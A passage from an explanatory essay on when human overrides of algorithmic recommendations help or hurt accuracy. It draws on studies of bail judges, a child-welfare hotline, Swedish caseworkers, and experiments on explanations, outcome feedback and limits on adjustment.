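About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. The judges released 83% of defendants, so per 100 cases they released about two more people who went on to misbehave. Because the release rate was the same, they also detained about two more people who would have behaved well, which lowered overall accuracy by roughly four percentage points.

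Many judges may have done worse than chance. Releasing people at random would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, the estimate for all defendants, whereas the actual rate among those released was 15.9%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than random selection, but the margin of error runs from about 42% to 97%.

The other 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm, though the data are compatible with anything from almost no such judges to one in five. It is much clearer that judges differed in skill. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

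Judges who cared about something else, such as preventing violent crime, might look unskilled by this measure. But when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did with extra information

The judges could interpret the model because they were trained in the scoring system and had a report on each defendant that listed every factor in the scores. The report also contained facts that were not used in the scores, such as whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone number. Judges usually decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The information they had that the algorithm did not use therefore came mostly from the report, and little of it came from the defendant's manner in court.

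To see how judges used information the algorithm lacked, Angelova and colleagues divided them into a more skilled and a less skilled group. The more skilled group was defined generously, as any judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on its inputs. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs alone. Both groups' predicted decisions led to almost the same misconduct rate, slightly above the algorithm's. The more skilled judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones, and the less skilled judges' were worse. The model already accounted for the shared inputs, so the difference probably came from everything else the judges knew.

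The less skilled judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whom a court officer had flagged as a threat to others, although that flag was a good predictor. A judge who concludes from an out-of-state address that a defendant will not return is reasoning much like the allocators, whose reasoning DeStefano and colleagues called overconfident troubleshooting.

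Irrelevant news affected them as well. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, the less skilled judges became less likely to release other, unconnected defendants. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the more skilled judges' rate barely changed. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that the judges had not learned anything lasting about risk.

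Angelova and colleagues also tried a more complex machine-learning model with the same inputs. It lowered misconduct by only 0.4 points more than the points system did, so the city lost little by using a model that judges could understand. No judge worked with an opaque version, so we don't know whether understanding the model made their overrides better or worse.

### A hotline with faulty scores

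Overrides looked considerably better in another earlier study, of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a program has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. When the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

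Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros, which left relevant history out of the calculation and gave staff the wrong score. Most of the errors were small, but they made it possible to study how staff responded to wrong scores, which no researcher could ethically have set up as an experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required approval.

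In a later analysis under the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff had a slight tendency to comply when the program mistakenly required an investigation, but in most of these cases they appropriately overruled it. Staff also caught cases in which the score understated the risk. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research by Bushway and co-authors on sentencing in Maryland, where clerical errors had altered the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but for violent offences they became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly lenient.

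The hotline staff's c was higher than their h, since they rejected a larger share of wrong scores than of right ones. They were therefore neither accepting scores blindly nor overruling them at random. Their overrides still may not have raised accuracy, because when the program is usually right, c has to be many times larger than h for overrides to help.

A score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the program would have calculated with correct data. Staff had heard the call and could look up the same county records themselves, so they could notice a family history that a working program would have taken into account. Part of their advantage therefore came from the program's fault, and the advantage would shrink once the county repaired it. Still, nobody knew about the fault at the time, and a county that had automated its decisions would have acted on every faulty score. The bail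 study has no comparable episode, so it may understate judges' value as a protection against breakdowns.

Staff could also have good reasons to override a correct score. The program estimated long-term risk, so a worker might reasonably close a high-risk case because the county had investigated the same family a few weeks earlier.

### Swedish caseworkers with two goals

Differences in aims also complicate the most recent field study, *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025). Sweden's public employment service uses a program that predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work. It recommends a support programme, such as coaching or training, for those at the highest risk of long unemployment, and leaves the others to search on their own. Caseworkers make the final decision. The booking system matches them with jobseekers roughly at random, so Rambjer could apply the bail study's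 method to records from 2022.

A jobseeker who joins a programme may find work because of it, so the records do not show how that person would have done without it. Rambjer therefore looked at the people whom caseworkers left to search for themselves. If caseworkers are good at identifying who needs no help, a large share of this group should find work. Caseworkers' overrides lowered that share by 1.3 percentage points, compared with following the algorithm and sending the same number of people to programmes. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

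Unlike the bail judges, these caseworkers had a good reason to override even a perfect prediction. The employment service wants to help the people in greatest need, but it also wants to raise total employment, and the person in greatest need may not benefit most from a training course. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they turned down a recommended programme. When the reason was that the jobseeker was likely to find work, those jobseekers did so more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer infers that poor prediction cannot fully explain the overrides, and that caseworkers were partly pursuing other aims. That is plausible, but caseworkers can do better than chance and still predict less well than the algorithm.

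If caseworkers departed from the recommendations to raise employment, they don't seem to have succeeded. Those who did so more often had lower employment among their jobseekers. Caseworkers also gave more programme places to people born in Sweden than the algorithm recommended, and employment in that group fell while employment among immigrants stayed the same. Caseworkers who paid less attention to need did have higher employment among the people they sent to programmes, but they may simply have chosen people who would have found work anyway.

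### Experience brings judgement and resistance

An employer might hope to solve the problem by letting only experienced staff overrule. The bail study gives little support to this, since neither years on the bench nor a law degree predicted which judges did well. (The one background that did was police work, and former police officers were less likely to be in the more skilled group.)

Allen and Choudhury argue in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* that experience has two opposing effects. It makes people better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes, though each additional year helps less than the one before. It also makes people more reluctant to accept advice, and this reluctance is strongest among experts. The benefit from an algorithm should therefore rise with experience at first and later fall.

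In one study, corporate IT support workers resolved some technical problems with their usual system and others with a machine-learning tool that listed the most likely solutions. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The researchers found in log files that both the least and the most experienced workers had ignored correct advice, apparently for different reasons. Beginners could not tell whether a suggested solution was any good. The most experienced workers were best able to judge, but in interviews they expressed confidence in their own understanding of the company's systems, and they felt responsible for any damage an accepted suggestion might cause.

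The result is about how much workers gained from the tool, so the most experienced workers did not necessarily resolve the fewest problems. They may have gained less because they were already good at the job. But the log files support Allen and Choudhury's interpretation, since even a skilled worker loses out by ignoring a correct solution.

The experts' sense of responsibility suggests that some people, like doctors with career concerns, overrule the algorithm without believing they know better. Bail judges may face the opposite incentive. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and the results are consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who follows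 a recommendation to release someone can point to it if the release goes badly. In both settings, the rate of overrides depends partly on who expects to be blamed, which better knowledge of the algorithm would not change.

When people think they know better than an algorithm, they may be overrating their own information. In research on fact-checking with AI, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to the AI's predictions, more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they underrated the AI. Explaining how the algorithm works mainly addresses the tendency to underrate it.

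### Telling people which inputs the program uses

None of these field studies shows whether seeing more of how the algorithm worked would have improved the overrides. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) tested this in online experiments. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions, and sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked.

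The researchers expected people to follow a simple habit, which they call *naïve advice-weighting*. A person who does this takes an average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and gives the algorithm the same weight every time:

final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction,

where w stays constant whether or not the person knows anything useful.

Suppose the program recommends eight bags for each of two shops, and the allocator always sends an amount halfway between the recommendation and their own estimate (w = 0.5). For an ordinary shop, the allocator has a vague feeling that twelve would be better and sends ten, but the shop needs only eight, so two are left over. For a shop beside a street festival, the allocator correctly expects a need for fourteen and sends eleven, which is three too few. No single w can correct both errors, because raising it helps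 the festival shop and makes the ordinary one worse. The allocator should follow the program for the ordinary shop (w = 0) and their own estimate for the festival shop (w = 1).

Participants did tend to behave in this way, and the habit raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced prediction error by 25%, even when they did not know how it combined them. The benefit came from better discrimination, as participants became better at judging how to depart from the algorithm's predictions. A third experiment encouraged people to stop averaging and instead start from the algorithm's figure, adjusting it only for their private information. The allocator, for example, would add six bags for the festival and none for a vague feeling. Encouraging this approach reduced error by 34%.

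A list of inputs can also prevent people from counting the same fact twice. Allocators who see promotions on the list, for example, know not to adjust for them again. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who imperfectly combines private information with an AI's recommendation. One of the mistakes the model includes is *correlation neglect*, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent.

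These results seem to conflict with the bread-shop experiment, where seeing the calculation made people use the algorithm less. The difference could be because those participants had no private information to apply, or because they saw arithmetic they could dispute instead of a list of inputs. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone private information, then showing some people only the inputs and others the full calculation.

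Until someone runs that test, the best case for interpretability in this area is for disclosing a program's inputs, which a company can do without replacing the program or explaining how it works. The bail study suggests that disclosure will not be enough when people cannot easily tell what the additional facts imply. Those judges had the algorithm's inputs and the additional facts on the same report, and most of them still used the additional facts badly. An allocator can easily guess that a street festival will bring in customers, but a judge will find it much harder to guess whether a missing telephone number means that a defendant will miss a court date, and a list of the algorithm's inputs does not contain the answer.

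## Whether feedback and the form of the override change the result

A bail judge could find out whether a missing telephone number matters only by learning what earlier defendants without one went on to do. Many explanations similarly give a program's reasons without showing how often recommendations based on them are right. In the example of Blackwell's argument, the loan officer gained from seeing the program's reasons only because the officer already knew that four in ten recommendations based on an old income figure were right. Outcome feedback can reveal such figures, so it might make a misleading explanation useful. The result may also depend on how far people are allowed to depart from a recommendation and whether they look at the explanation.

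### Explanations with and without feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Most gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had a single session with no practice and no outcome feedback, and the median number of cases was 30. Only ten studies gave feedback in any of their conditions, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't.

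The reanalysis measures *synergy*, which is how much better people with AI performed than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. Synergy is again given in standard deviations, and a negative figure means that people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

| Conditions | Results pooled | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
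| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In conditions with explanations, synergy was about 0.60 higher (interval 0 to 0.94) when people also got feedback. Feedback made no clear difference in conditions without explanations. We would expect this pattern if people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

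The evidence that feedback causes the improvement is weak. The most favourable estimate comes from 24 results in at most ten studies, and its interval includes zero. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues found positive synergy mainly where people were already better than the AI, so a few such tasks among the feedback studies could produce the same pattern. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding other study characteristics to the analysis, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 versions. They still call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

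The −0.31 compares people who received AI advice with explanations to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. It doesn't mean that adding explanations made the advice less useful, since people could gain from an explanation and still do worse than the AI.

These figures also don't separate helpful from harmful overrides. If the AI performs better than the people using it, they can raise synergy to zero by accepting all its recommendations, but to get above zero they have to correct some of its errors. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies, in which people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when the task offered informative signals. This suggests that people made fewer harmful overrides when they had those signals, but it provides little evidence about helpful ones.

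Thirty cases may be too few to learn from. If one application in ten uses an old income figure, the loan officer will see about three of them. Only 40% of the recommendations based on old figures are right, but there is a 35% chance that at least two of the three will be, in which case the officer will conclude that the reason is sound. A real lender has more cases but worse feedback, since it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

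### An experiment that varied both

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of experiment that the 74 studies lacked. They recruited 800 people on one online platform and repeated the experiment with 711 on another. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced either the AI's estimates in general or its estimate for that couple. Half of the groups learned the outcome after each couple.

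Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by the *weight of advice*:

(initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − AI's estimate).

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person went past the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

Feedback raised the weight of advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by at most half as much, and not reliably. Feedback also reduced the error of the final estimates, by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the second. The charts had no detectable effect on error, with or without feedback. The only direct test here therefore showed no sign that feedback makes explanations useful. However, participants had just ten scored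 couples to learn from, and bar charts may be harder to learn from than other explanations.

Ahn and colleagues' findings help explain why people who trusted the AI more did not do much better. Feedback pushed people to both extremes. The share of estimates that went past the AI's figure rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. When following the AI had made someone's estimate worse, that person tended to trust it less and make larger errors on the next couple of estimates. A single bad experience is very weak evidence about an AI that is right about 79% of the time, so many of these reactions were probably harmful overrides.

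Going past the AI's figure is less clearly a mistake. Ahn and colleagues measured error as the distance between the estimate and the outcome, which they counted as 100% if the couple wanted a second date and 0% if not. If a couple really has a 70% chance of wanting one, an estimate of 70% is off by 42 points on average, and an estimate of 100% is off by 30. In the experiment, errors kept shrinking until people moved about twice the distance from their initial estimate to the AI's figure. However, participants' pay depended on the squared error, so an estimate of 70% would have earned them the most on average.

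Other experiments suggest that feedback is not enough. The medical students learned the right answer after every case and still scored below the AI with explanations. Showing bread-shop participants a running total of the algorithm's profit did not significantly increase their use of the algorithm.

People may also get better at the task itself, which makes help less valuable. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a pool of raters checking facts without help was right 75.1% of the time in an early round and 82.7% in a later one, after more practice. Showing raters evidence had been the most effective form of AI assistance earlier, but by the later round it no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the cases left to people. Dividing the cases between people and the AI according to confidence still significantly improved accuracy. A company that tests explanations on new staff may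 therefore measure a benefit that shrinks as they gain experience.

### Letting people adjust the answer

The experiments on adjustment began with a different problem: people often abandon an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict 20 American students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. All of them knew that a statistical model was available and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could replace any ten of the 20.

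How far people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when the limit was 2. In both studies, people who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors than people who couldn't.

Nearly all of this improvement came from wider use of the model. In a third study, people learned how they had done in a first round of forecasts, then chose a method for a second. Average errors in the second round were 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on themselves, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles, and 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely. Small adjustments had no measurable effect, and free adjustments made the forecasts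 worse. These groups weren't random because people had picked their method, but people randomly offered the option of limited adjustments also did better than those offered free adjustments.

Combining these errors with the rates of use in the first study gives rough estimates of overall accuracy. The average error would be about 22.5 percentiles with a model that nobody may change, because two thirds of people ignore it, and about 19.5 with limited adjustment.

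Most companies in this debate, including Tapestry, already let staff overrule the algorithm, so they have this benefit. The finding that matters for them is that limiting adjustments reduced errors without putting people off. In the third study, people who had adjusted within limits were about as satisfied with the process as those who had adjusted freely, and were as likely to choose it again after seeing its errors.

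A limit on the size of overrides stops an allocator acting on a vague feeling from sending four unwanted bags to an ordinary shop, but it also blocks the best overrides. If the program recommends eight bags for a shop beside a street festival that needs fourteen, an allocator who may add only two leaves the shop four short. Dietvorst and colleagues couldn't observe this drawback, because their participants knew nothing about the students that the model didn't. Where staff have rare but important information, a limit on the number of overrides might work better, since it lets them change a few recommendations by any amount.

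Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same student task with 292 people in Switzerland and allowed unlimited adjustments. Participants chose between almost identical forecasts from an algorithm and from another person. Being able to adjust the forecasts made them choose the algorithm more often, by 7 percentage points from 66%, but it also raised the average error of the submitted forecasts from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Since both sources were equally accurate, choosing the algorithm more often could not make up for the bad adjustments, whereas it did in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues.

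People were also slightly less likely to adjust the forecasts with the largest errors (60%, compared with 64% of the others), and they made smaller changes when they did. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake". That may be too harsh, because the monitors saw only the facts the model had used, and a forecast that is 26 percentiles out usually concerns a student whose score doesn't fit those facts. Perhaps nobody could have identified these cases. An allocator who can see roadworks outside the shop is better placed to spot an error, and the experiment provides little evidence about how such a person would do.

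### Adjustment and interpretability compared

If people want control because they don't understand the model, showing them how it works might make adjustment unnecessary. It might also help them adjust it better. Bohlen and colleagues tested both ideas in a bicycle-rental experiment that repeated the adjustment study. They showed half of the participants charts of how the model worked and told everyone that it was off by about 80 bicycles on average. The table gives participants' average errors.

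| What participants could do | With charts | Without charts | All | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model unchanged or not at all | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 | 51.1% |
| Change its predictions by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 | 73.9% |
| Change its predictions freely | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 | No choice, all saw them |

Limited adjustment raised use by nearly 23 percentage points and cut the average error by 19 bicycles, and both effects were statistically significant. The charts had small, statistically insignificant effects on use and error, and seeing them did not significantly change the effects of adjustment.

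The free group did best here because everyone in it saw the model's predictions, whereas people in the other groups who rejected the model had to work without them. Even so, its average error of 100 was well above the model's usual 80, so free adjustments probably made the predictions worse overall. However, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Each participant made just 20 predictions, so some of the 68 will have beaten the model by luck.

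The charts appeared to help most in the row where nobody could adjust anything, so they can't have improved anyone's overrides there, though the differences between the rows could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the charts may have taught people how weather and time of day affect rentals, which would help those who rejected the model and predicted alone. In the accuracy calculation, that would raise s, the accuracy of unaided decisions, without changing h or c.

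### When people choose not to look

Most experiments put the explanation on the screen and assume that people read it, but at work people often have to click a button to see it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes the lending experiment in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI*, where the AI had marked down women and borrowers who weren't white. It reports that when participants had the choice, about 80% looked at the AI's risk prediction but only about 45% looked at the explanation.

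*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes a study in which 2,512 participants judged pairs of $10,000 loan requests from unemployed people. The AI gave one borrower in each pair less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. Participants could fund only the safer borrower, as the AI recommended, or approve both loans. The plan registered before the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), counts approving both as an override.

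Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar only if the loans were repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. That gap nearly disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, such as whether a phone number was odd or even. These participants apparently avoided the explanation because they didn't want to learn that their profitable decision rested on discrimination, rather than to avoid extra reading.

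Seeing explanations that revealed the role of race and gender made people 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. If those who declined to look would have reacted the same way, making the explanation optional prevents about four overrides in every 100 decisions, because 55% declined. Judged by repayment alone, nearly all of those overrides would be harmful, because the AI estimates that the extra borrower's risk of default is above 90%.

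People can also skip an explanation that would improve their predictions. In Chan's secondary experiment, the AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent that time on a full-time professional course. This gave them good grounds to doubt the rating if the employment gap was the AI's reason. Learning the reason had therefore become more valuable, but participants offered less for it than before. Staff who make the same mistake will miss helpful overrides that their own information made possible.

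Optional explanations therefore have smaller effects, good or bad, than trials suggest. If reading an explanation raises accuracy by one percentage point, close to the average in the pooled experiments, and 45% of staff open it, the company's accuracy rises by less than half a point. The figure could be higher or lower, because the people who open an explanation may not be the ones who would benefit most from it.
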